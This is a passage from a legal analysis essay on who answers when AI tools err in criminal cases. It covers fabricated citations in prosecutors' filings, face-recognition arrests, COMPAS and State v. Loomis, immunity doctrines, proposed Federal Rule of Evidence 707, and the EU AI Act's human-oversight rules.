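Elish's claim fits this case better. The office attributed the problem to two deputies and removed a junior prosecutor from her cases, while its leaders described the training they had since provided. But Maxwell had far more control than a pilot in a failing aircraft. She could have checked every citation before filing, and nothing in the record suggests she had only minutes to do so. Elish's idea better explains what happened after the defence complained. If Maxwell's account is true, Stuart had more control than she did over how long the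 false citations stayed before the court. That account also suits Maxwell, since anyone who shares the blame for a mistake would rather be seen as the crumple zone.

The case therefore favours Tigard's side on the moral question. Several people had enough control to be responsible for something, and the referee may be able to work out how much. But the office took 176 days after filing the Kjoller answer to concede that the answer looked like the work of AI. Getting that concession required a nonprofit with several lawyers on the case and an order from the state's highest court. A defendant with an overworked lawyer and no such help would probably have got no explanation.

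A face match is a harder case for Tigard's argument. A detective can't check a ranking of look-alikes the way a prosecutor can look up a precedent, so she isn't to blame merely because the software ranked the wrong man first. But she is still responsible for looking for other evidence before the arrest.

### When a warrant rests on an AI error

Suppose the detective in Daniel Marsh's case had applied for a warrant to arrest him and search his flat. The application says that a neighbour identified Marsh, but it omits that a face search produced his name and that the neighbour saw only one photograph.

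The US Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) allows Marsh to challenge a warrant if the officer who applied for it made a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court removes the false statement and decides whether the rest of the application establishes probable cause. If it doesn't, the warrant is void and the prosecution generally can't use the evidence that police found with it. Many courts apply the same test to omissions by adding the missing facts to the application. Probable cause is a low standard, so a judge might still find it after adding the facts missing from the application in Marsh's case. The challenge would then fail even if the detective had left those facts out on purpose.

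The bigger obstacle is the officer's state of mind. Carelessness isn't enough to break the rule, so an officer who sincerely believed an invented sentence in an AI-drafted report has not broken it. Under *Franks*, courts also examine the officer's honesty, not a private informant's. Software is neither honest nor dishonest, so the defence has to show that the officer had obvious reasons to doubt its output. A printed warning like the one on the Detroit lead report would help show this.

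The good-faith exception usually lets prosecutors use evidence that police found while reasonably relying on a warrant that turns out to be invalid. The Supreme Court created this exception in *United States v. Leon* (1984) and applied its reasoning to a computer record in *Herring v. United States* (2009). Officers had arrested Bennie Herring and found drugs and a gun after a neighbouring county's database listed a warrant for him that a court had recalled five months earlier. The Court allowed the evidence because the mistake was isolated negligence, but suggested that it might decide differently if police were reckless in maintaining a records system or if errors were systemic.

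Lawyers could use that distinction against a faulty AI tool, but they would need a record of its errors across many cases. A department that doesn't keep its AI drafts can't supply that record, and may not know the tool's error rate itself. Excluding evidence also helps innocent people least, because if the police search Marsh's flat and find nothing, there is no evidence to exclude.

### Evidence that the prosecutor never saw

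The prosecutor's duty to disclose evidence that favours the defence is stricter, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The Supreme Court established it in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), and *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extended it to evidence known to the police, which prosecutors must find out about.

If Marsh's neighbour told an officer that the burglar was taller, and the prosecutor's search tool missed that minute of video, the prosecutor can't defend herself by blaming the tool. A court would ask whether there is a reasonable probability that the evidence would have changed the result. It would consider all the undisclosed evidence together, so several small omissions could add up to a violation.

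But someone has to find the recording first, and a convicted defendant may have no lawyer looking for it. The rule also mainly protects the fairness of trials, while most US defendants plead guilty. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Court held that before a guilty plea, the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose evidence that merely undermines a witness. The duty in *Kyles* extends to people acting on the government's behalf, but it is unsettled whether that covers what a software company knows about its own product's errors. When a defendant does win, the usual remedy is a new trial, which corrects the error but doesn't penalize the prosecutor personally.

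### Can the injured person sue?

Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Police officers have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they broke a rule so clearly established that any reasonable officer would have known it. Courts have decided few cases about generative AI in police work, so an officer can often argue that no earlier decision made the rule clear. That argument is weaker if the plaintiff claims an arrest without probable cause, because the rule against such arrests is long-standing.

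Other people's approval can strengthen an officer's defence. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Supreme Court counted it in the officers' favour that a superior, a prosecutor and a judge had all approved their warrant application. If Marsh's detective relied on the software, her sergeant relied on her, and the judge relied on them both, each approval makes the detective look more reasonable, even if nobody checked the original match.

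A city has no qualified immunity, but it isn't automatically liable for what its employees do. The plaintiff must show that a policy, a custom or deliberately indifferent training caused the violation. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out a $14 million award to a man who had spent 18 years in prison after New Orleans prosecutors withheld a blood test. The Court ruled that he hadn't proved a pattern of similar violations that would have put the office on notice. By the same reasoning, a police department's first serious AI error is the hardest to sue over, because later victims can cite earlier errors if someone recorded them.

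Prosecutors have much stronger protection. *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976) gives them absolute immunity from damages for their work as advocates in court, even when they act in bad faith. They have only qualified immunity when they act as investigators or swear to facts in a warrant application as a witness would. Maxwell's answer in the Kjoller case was advocacy. Her verification under penalty of perjury probably wouldn't change that, because the fabricated material concerned law, not events she claimed to know about. *Van de Kamp v. Goldstein* (2009) extended absolute immunity to supervisors for trial-related training and oversight, which would probably protect Stuart too.

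Suing the county might not help Kjoller either. California's highest court treats district attorneys as state officers when they prosecute crimes or set policy for doing so, and Section 1983 doesn't allow damages against a state. In *Imbler*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that its immunity rule would leave some wronged defendants without compensation, because it feared that constant lawsuits would make prosecutors timid. It pointed to criminal law and professional discipline as the remaining checks on prosecutors, so the case for immunity is weaker if those checks are weak.

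### Fines and professional discipline

California lawyers may not knowingly misquote the law to a court or leave a false statement uncorrected. A lawyer who honestly believed an AI-invented case was real didn't break that rule by filing it, though she may have been incompetent. Once an opponent shows her that the case doesn't exist, leaving it in place is much harder to excuse. On this view, the failure to correct the Kjoller answer in the 163 days after the defence objected is more serious than Maxwell's original filing. Courts can also impose sanctions for a false citation without proof of dishonesty.

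Managers must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them follow the rules. Santina and colleagues could find no California decision on how this duty applies to AI citations. They cite a New York trial court that ruled against a supervising lawyer in January 2026 because he didn't understand the technology well enough to oversee its use and hadn't made sure that his subordinate's explanation was candid. That was a civil case in another state, but the second failing is close to what Kjoller's lawyers allege against Stuart.

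A workable policy can be short. Salt Lake County's prosecutors must read the sources themselves even though their AI research tools run within closed systems, according to KSL. Specialised legal research tools still need that check because they can hallucinate too.

Courts have fined defence lawyers for smaller errors. In *United States v. Hayes* (2025), a federal court in Sacramento fined a public defender $1,500 over one fictitious case and quotation, which he had called an inadvertent error. The judge also reported him to the state bar and sent the order to every judge in the district. A California appeals court fined another lawyer $10,000 in 2025 even though he had expressed remorse. Sanctions are still far from automatic. The Los Angeles Times cites researcher Damien Charlotin's database, which lists more than 130 California filings containing AI falsehoods, and reports that 19 lawyers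 and self-represented people have been fined since the $10,000 penalty.

In February 2026, Wisconsin judge David Hughes sanctioned Kenosha County District Attorney Xavier Solis by striking out a brief that contained false citations and didn't disclose its use of AI, according to FOX6 News' *Kenosha County DA sanctioned; AI use called into question*. Hughes also dismissed the burglary charges in the case, but CBS News' *Kenosha County, Wisconsin judge sanctions prosecutor over AI use in court filings* reports that a defence lawyer confirmed the dismissal rested only on a lack of probable cause. Striking the brief was quick and fair to the defendants, but it was a mild penalty because Solis was going to lose the motion anyway.

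Kate Chatfield's association of California public defenders argues for tougher sanctions because prosecutors' mistakes are less likely to come to light. That is a good argument for deterrence, but a heavy fine also gives a junior lawyer another reason to hide an error. A court that wants prompt corrections should therefore treat an early admission much more leniently than a late one.

### Can the vendor be liable?

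A defendant who sues the company behind a tool has to show that the law treats software as a product, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. June Rodgers made a product liability claim against the foundation that developed the PSA after a man released by a New Jersey court was accused of killing her son days later. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected her claim under state law because the foundation didn't distribute the PSA commercially and the court didn't consider a risk formula to be anything like a physical object.

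A company that sells police software couldn't rely on the first of those reasons, and courts may be reconsidering the second. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a companion chatbot to go ahead. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere.

Causation would still be difficult to prove. A face recognition company can show that its results carried a warning, and a company that drafts reports can show that the officer promised to review the text. These warnings and promises are useful, but they also move responsibility from the seller to the user. Elish's theory fits best here because the company designs both the product and the acknowledgement that the officer signs. Cities have more bargaining power than defendants, so a police department could make the vendor pay for errors above an agreed rate, but it would have to measure that rate.

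### Germany pays without finding someone to blame

US law mostly ties compensation to proof that an official did something seriously wrong. Under Germany's law on compensation for criminal prosecution measures, the state generally pays people for time in pretrial custody if a court acquits them or the authorities drop the case for lack of evidence. Claimants don't have to prove that an officer, a prosecutor or a judge was at fault. The state can refuse to pay if, for example, the person brought the detention on themselves through gross negligence.

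In 2020 parliament set the rate at 75 euros a day, plus proven financial losses. If Marsh spent three weeks in a German jail because of a bad face match, he would get 1,575 euros and any wages he lost. The sum is small, but he could claim it without showing how the software failed. When an official breaches a duty through negligence, the state normally pays the damages and can recover the money from the official only if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent.

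This system deals with one part of an accountability gap. Marsh would get money, but nobody would have to explain his arrest or stop the police from repeating the mistake. The payments are also small enough for a police force to ignore. New EU rules for products sold from December 2026 explicitly treat software as a product. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they may not help someone whose only loss was his freedom.

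### What can the judge do about it?

Judges have absolute immunity from damages for their decisions, but they can refuse to rely on material that nobody has properly vouched for. Court Commissioner Daniel Fenzel did this in Phoenix after a drink-driving arrest on 29 October 2026. The trooper's report disclosed help from a tool called Truleo AI. Fenzel couldn't tell how much of the report the software had written, so he could not find probable cause and released the suspect, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. Prosecutors later charged the man.

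ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes a second case that November, in which Fenzel found no probable cause for a felony assault charge, mainly because the AI-assisted police report described no specific threat. He upheld the lesser charges but gave the report limited weight. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had already drafted wording for officers to explain how they used AI.

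Fenzel's approach puts pressure on police departments without a lawsuit, and it works before a defendant has spent months in jail. But it penalises the trooper who disclosed the software, when an officer who pasted the same text into a report without disclosing its source would have avoided the penalty. Judges who follow Fenzel will therefore need a way to detect undisclosed use, or at least a serious penalty for it.

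The table lists what each person in such a case could have checked and what they risk in the United States by not checking.

| | What they could have checked | What they may face | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Whether the report matches the recording, and whether anything besides the software's lead points to the suspect | Discipline at work, a civil suit, loss of the evidence | Honest mistakes rarely void a warrant; qualified immunity |
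| Supervisor | Whether staff had training, whether samples of their work were accurate, and whether they corrected known errors | Discipline at work; for lawyers, also professional discipline | No automatic liability for a subordinate's error |
| Prosecutor | Every citation, and how the police found the suspect | A fine, a struck filing, a report to the state bar, a new trial for the defendant | Absolute immunity from damages for work in court |
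| Vendor | How often the tool errs in real use, and whether users can trace an error | Loss of the contract, a claim by the customer, a product liability suit | Courts may not treat the software as a product, and the user signed for the result |
| Judge | Whether the cited cases exist, and what evidence supports the arrest apart from the AI output | Reversal on appeal; judicial discipline for misconduct | Absolute immunity from damages |

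## Can a defendant see and challenge what the AI contributed?

An AI error has consequences for police or prosecutors only if someone finds it, and the defendant has the strongest reason to look. To contest an AI output, his lawyer needs to be told that someone used the software. She also needs the inputs, the method, the error rates, and a person she can question. The table applies these requirements to the face search that produced Daniel Marsh's name.

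| What the defence needs | In Marsh's case | Can an explanation in plain words replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that his name came from a face search | No, because he must know about the search before he can ask for an explanation |
| Inputs | The original still, any edited copy, and details of the photograph database | No, because the explanation may repeat a mistake in them |
| Method | The program, its version and the minimum similarity it accepted | Sometimes |
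| Error rates | How often the program returns the wrong person from stills this poor | No |
| A person to question | The examiner who ran the search and chose him from the list | No, though it may show whether calling the examiner is worthwhile |

For generative AI, the inputs include the prompt, which can reveal more than the finished text. In a civil case over a fatal 2020 explosion in Houston, an engineer hired by 3M as an expert asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault," according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The opposing lawyers obtained about 350 pages of his chat history after they noticed ChatGPT output among 14,000 pages of documents. In another civil case, a federal magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's prompts, but the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

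### When is an explanation enough?

If court staff tell Marsh that his failure-to-appear score went up because he missed a hearing fourteen months ago, he knows which record to challenge. He would gain little from seeing the rest of the PSA's points. But the explanation doesn't help him argue that the formula gives missed hearings too much weight, because it would sound just as sensible if the weight were twice what the data support.

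Explanations are less useful for other tools. In a facial recognition search, "The software found his face the most similar" only restates the result. If a lawyer asks a language model why it wrote a sentence, the model generates a plausible answer that may not describe how it produced the sentence.

An inaccurate tool can come with a convincing explanation, so the defence also needs the right error rates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Marsh's lawyer would learn more by asking what share of people with Marsh's score missed court than by asking for the tool's overall accuracy. That question tests calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens, and very few validation studies report it.

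### State v. Loomis: the secret formula

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) recounts that prosecutors in La Crosse charged Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales.

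The presentence report also cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

Loomis claimed that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, in three ways:

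- He couldn't check whether the sentence rested on accurate information, because the company treated the weights as a trade secret.
- The score described a group, and he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case.
- The assessment took his gender into account.

On the first claim, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that rested partly on information the defence had never seen. Bradley found the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had received the same COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions and answers that he could check, including one that recorded 12 earlier arrests. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

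The court rejected the second claim because the score had not determined the sentence. On the third, it accepted that including gender could make predictions more accurate and found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

Loomis lost, but the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. Judges may consider a risk score at sentencing, but they may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community.

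That distinction is hard to apply. A judge has little reason to read a score that can never change a sentence, but a score that can will sometimes make the difference between probation and prison. The best defence of the rule is that a factor such as an apology can tip a close case without being enough to decide it alone. But Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis had no way to test that.

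Two justices who agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* wanted to tighten the rule. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, which still leaves the defendant to guess how the judge reasoned. Justice Abrahamson would require judges to set out a meaningful process of reasoning about the tool on the record. Her requirement is more useful to a defendant because an appeal court can see whether the judge met it. She also thought the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, and that the court should have accepted a brief from the developer.

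### Does a warning make up for secrecy?

The court required written warnings in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS risk assessment. In its discussion of accuracy, Bradley's opinion lists four things that the judge must learn:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
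- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Users must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

The court also wrote that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals, and that the developer did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

These warnings could help a judge who would otherwise take a score of 8 as a scientific fact about the defendant. But the judge can't learn from a standard warning whose score is wrong. Suppose mistakes in the recorded answers raise the scores of 5 defendants in 100 from 5 to 8, and the warning leads the judge to give every score half its usual weight. Those five defendants still suffer half the effect of the mistake, and the judge also discounts the 95 scores without such a mistake, including low scores that would have helped defendants.

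Loomis could have corrected a wrong answer in the report without seeing the formula. If the report listed 12 arrests and he had only 2, the corrections department could run the software again with the right number, and both sides could see how much the score changed. Courts could offer this without disclosing any trade secret. Rerunning the software wouldn't reveal a badly chosen weight, though, because the second score would use the same weight.

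The most direct evidence on the warnings comes from an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. The participants, 878 US lay people with jury experience, saw COMPAS predictions for 50 past defendants whose later behaviour was known. The Wisconsin warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. The results were essentially the same when the researchers simplified the warnings' language and added that the predictions were not very accurate.

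In one version, participants received feedback, a reward for correct answers and strong graphical warnings. They followed the predictions less, especially when the predictions were closer to the truth. They became more sceptical but no better at recognising errors.

Judges may respond differently, and the experiment concerned bail rather than sentencing, the issue in Loomis. A comparison of Wisconsin sentences before and after July 2016 would be better evidence, but researchers do not appear to have published one. So far, there is little evidence that a warning can replace information about how the tool works.

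### Trade secrets and the right to a defence

Companies argue that their methods took years to develop and that a competitor could copy them. They also say that validation studies test software better than reading its source code, the instructions that programmers write. A study of thousands of cases can show how often a tool is wrong more clearly than a lawyer reading the code can. But the study may not include the conditions of a particular case, and it can't show whether the program works as documented.

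In 2016, a federal judge in New York ordered the city's laboratory to give the defence the code for its DNA software, which calculates how strongly a mixed sample points to a suspect. The defence expert found that the program discarded some data in ways that users might not have known about.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code of a commercial DNA program, TrueAllele, so that the defence could challenge its reliability before trial. The company had offered to let the defence inspect the code under terms that included a $1 million penalty for leaks. The company estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The court instead chose a protective order, which lets defence experts examine the code but forbids them to share it.

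A protective order resolves most of the commercial objection, because the defendant wants to test the program, not sell it. But the order does not pay for an expert, so a public defender with a burglary case may have the right to inspect the code without having anyone who can read it.

The defence may not need the code to challenge a face search. After an armed robbery in 2019, detectives in New Jersey asked New York's police to run a face search, which produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from photographs. Prosecutors didn't plan to use the search at trial, and the trial judge refused Arteaga's request for details of it.

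In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the appeals court reversed that decision and ordered disclosure of information about the software and its error rates, the original and any edited probe images, the other candidates, and the examiner's qualifications. The court reasoned that this material could help the defendant challenge the identification, criticise the investigation and point to another suspect.

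The police could supply most of what Arteaga asked for, including the edited still and the list of candidates, without revealing trade secrets about how the vendor's software compares faces. The ruling binds only New Jersey's trial courts, and a defendant can use it only if he knows about the search.

### Proposed Rule 707

US evidence law has a gap even when prosecutors present the AI output openly. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable, including any AI tool the expert used. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule doesn't clearly apply when the witness merely pressed the button on a face recognition program and has no idea how it works. (Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules.)

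Law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a starker example in the abstract of a forthcoming article, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. In his title, Bellin proposes a "hearsay solution," after the rule that generally keeps out statements made outside court. Furman's committee considers that rule a poor fit because it exists to secure cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software.

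The committee published its own solution, Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. Where "machine-generated" evidence came without an expert but would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, it would have to pass the same tests as an expert's testimony. After the comments, the committee prepared a stricter draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead. A party offering AI evidence without an expert witness would have to show that the evidence:

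- will help the judge or jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The party would ordinarily need an expert to establish this before trial, even if no expert then testified to the jury. It would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

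The draft's explanatory note also lists questions about what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A prosecutor would have trouble answering them if the text came from a tool that discards its drafts, as Draft One did. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude the evidence if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, but an expert could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. The committee would not let an explanation make up for missing error rates.

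### The objections and the delay

Most critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a US advocacy group, objected that the phrase, taken literally, covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried about the effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The redraft may still be too broad, since its definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which could include a phone's route planner.

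The Washington Legal Foundation also argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered this kind of criticism by saying that the current rules already allow AI evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her argument is the stronger one when applied to the redraft, because the redraft ordinarily requires an expert where the existing rules may not.

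Cost is a more serious objection. Commenters warned that only richer parties could afford the experts. In a criminal case, the burden would usually fall on the prosecution because it offers most of the AI evidence. But a defendant who wanted to use software to show that a recording had been misheard would need an expert too. Vendors may also refuse to reveal their training data and error rates, as National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out. The prosecutor might then have to do without the evidence, which gives police a reason to buy tools that outsiders can test.

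Some commenters told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the redraft for a new round of comments until it had consulted technical experts. At its Boston meeting on 15 October, panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were moving towards shelving the AI rules project. Rule 707 was therefore not in force at the end of 2026. Before the autumn setbacks, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put its earliest possible start more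 than three years away.

The committee has also drafted a rule for suspected deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images. If Marsh claimed that the pharmacy footage was fake, he would first need evidence of fabrication. The prosecution would then have to show that the footage was more likely than not genuine. The committee has kept this draft in reserve, partly because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

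### Why evidence rules miss most of the case

Rule 707 would probably not have helped Marsh. The prosecutor doesn't need to show the jury the face match, because the neighbour can identify him in person. The PSA score appears at the bail hearing and any COMPAS score at sentencing, and the Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply at either stage or to warrants. State rules generally leave similar gaps. When Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the reliability test for expert evidence, the Wisconsin court declined to consider the argument because the evidence rules don't govern sentencing.

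These exceptions exist for practical reasons. Police may need a warrant within hours, and the suspect isn't there to object. Requiring experts at bail hearings could keep people in jail while they wait for a hearing. Sentencing judges have traditionally considered a wide range of information, much of it from relatives and employers who might help the defendant. These reasons justify informal hearings, but not withholding the inputs to a score, which court staff can print on one page.

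The right to question witnesses has similar limits. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors can't have one expert relay an absent analyst's statements if those statements were made as evidence for a prosecution. This could help a defendant at trial question the examiner who chose a face match, if prosecutors relied on the examiner's conclusion. It doesn't let the defendant question the software, and it doesn't help someone who, like Loomis, pleads guilty.

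### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act applies both in and outside trials. It covers decisions that a person or body using a high-risk AI system makes based on its output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

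The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain police tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk of reoffending. It also includes remote face recognition and tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The list generally excludes software that only helps with administration, so Article 86 may not cover a program that drafts police reports, even when a judge relies on the report.

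The Act also leaves unclear how much the AI must have contributed to a decision for the right to apply. The article covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI output, but the Act's introductory text refers to decisions based mainly on one. A prosecutor could argue that she charged Marsh because of the neighbour's identification, not the face match that led police to the neighbour. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and governments may want to restrict it while an investigation is secret.

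Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it may already apply. But the postponed chapter contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a defendant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 can expect a dispute about whether any system qualifies yet.

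Article 86 would have given Loomis little that he didn't already have. His judge had told him in open court that the COMPAS score was one reason for ruling out probation, and the article doesn't expressly entitle anyone to a tool's weights or error rates. It could do more for someone who has received no reasons but suspects that software affected the decision, though people who don't suspect this may never ask. Article 26 of the Act requires users of listed systems to inform the people affected, but for law enforcement an older directive applies, which lets governments delay or withhold the information.

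## Which safeguards keep the decision with the human judge?

The defendant receives an explanation under Article 86 after the judge has decided. Other rules are meant to protect the decision while the judge is making it. Nearly all of them rely on human oversight, meaning a person must understand the AI system's output, check it and be able to reject it. The rules differ in how much they require of that person, and few require evidence that the oversight takes place.

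### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply only to the uses it lists as high-risk. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples, classifies tools that criminal courts use to predict reoffending as high-risk and rules out an exemption because the tools profile people.

The Act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. The Commission considers a risk score for a person in custody exempt, because detention on suspicion is a verifiable fact linking that person to a crime. In Daniel Marsh's case, that fact would be an arrest based on a face match, so if the match was wrong, the error would also make it lawful to score him.

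The Act might not cover a tool like the PSA. The Act applies to software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Statisticians derived the PSA's weights from data, but a clerk can add up the points on paper. A European court that adopted such a checklist might therefore owe Marsh none of the Act's protections.

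The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives another set of examples for software that judges use themselves. A program that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk, and so is one that reads the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply to them. Keyword search and transcription are outside the category. A program that compares the judge's finished draft with the case file and points out facts she hasn't addressed is exempt, as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve them.

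This last exemption is sensible, because a check that comes after the draft can't replace the judge's own first view. The Commission also exempts software that builds a chronology from the evidence. That is harder to defend, because a chronology can omit a key record just as a summary can.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the oversight duty. The provider of a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. But a judge who can do all of this may still agree with the system without opening the case file.

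Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a supplier that puts a warning on the screen has no control over whether a judge gets only four minutes for a bail hearing. They also argue that a duty about awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the warning appears, but not whether the judge had it in mind when she agreed with the system.

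Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes some face searches. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule would also have done little to protect Robert Williams in Detroit, because two officers comparing his face with the same poor-quality image would both have been repeating the software's comparison.

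None of this applies to the listed uses until 2 December 2027. Under the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already in use on that date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court that bought a drafting tool in 2026 could therefore use the same version until August 2030 without being subject to Article 14. The regulation also reworded the duty to support staff's understanding of AI, so that employers don't have to guarantee any particular level.

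### When does a score count as the decision?

An older EU rule instead restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which the UK's legislation website carries under *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), requires countries to prohibit such decisions if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A law can authorise exceptions, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

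The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, because a judge signs every bail order. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made avoidance harder in a credit case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

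The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A defendant with a COMPAS score is in much the same position, since the company that produced the score doesn't sentence anyone and the judge doesn't know the formula.

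The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, not the directive on law enforcement, though the relevant provisions are similarly worded. Even if the reasoning also applies to the directive, a defendant would have trouble using it. The result depended on the German court's finding that a poor score led the lender to refuse in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). In Dane County, by contrast, the judge who saw a recommendation for cash bail imposed it only about half the time.

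High agreement is also an uncertain sign of reliance, since the lender might have refused the same people without the score. And because the test looks at the general practice, it could fail to protect Marsh. If judges in his county reject half of the recommendations, he will find it hard to show that the score decided his case, even if his own judge followed it without reading anything else.

### What court rules leave to the judge

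UNESCO's AI guidelines for courts set out 15 principles, including human oversight and auditability, with advice for both court systems and individual judges. UNESCO launched them on 4 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. In the same week, the Council of Europe's commission on court efficiency (CEPEJ) adopted its own *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). UNESCO's guidelines respond to a lack of training. According to OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*, 44 per cent of the judicial staff surveyed already used AI, but only 9 per cent had received training. Neither set of guidelines binds a judge unless her country adopts it.

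National rules are more specific. A December 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court forbids using AI to rule in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output may serve only as a reference, the judge remains responsible, and users may decline to use the tools or stop at any time.

In July 2025, the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala adopted a stricter policy for its district courts. Judges may not use AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. They may use approved tools for limited tasks such as translation, but a person must check the results, and the courts must record each use.

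The guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, relies more on personal responsibility. It accepts AI for summaries and administrative work but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges are responsible for everything issued in their name, but they don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

| | Forbids | Requires | Leaves to the judge |
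|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk tools | Predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the tool | How carefully to check an output before agreeing |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Decisions by software alone, unless a law authorises them | Safeguards, including human intervention, where a law does | How much the human must do |
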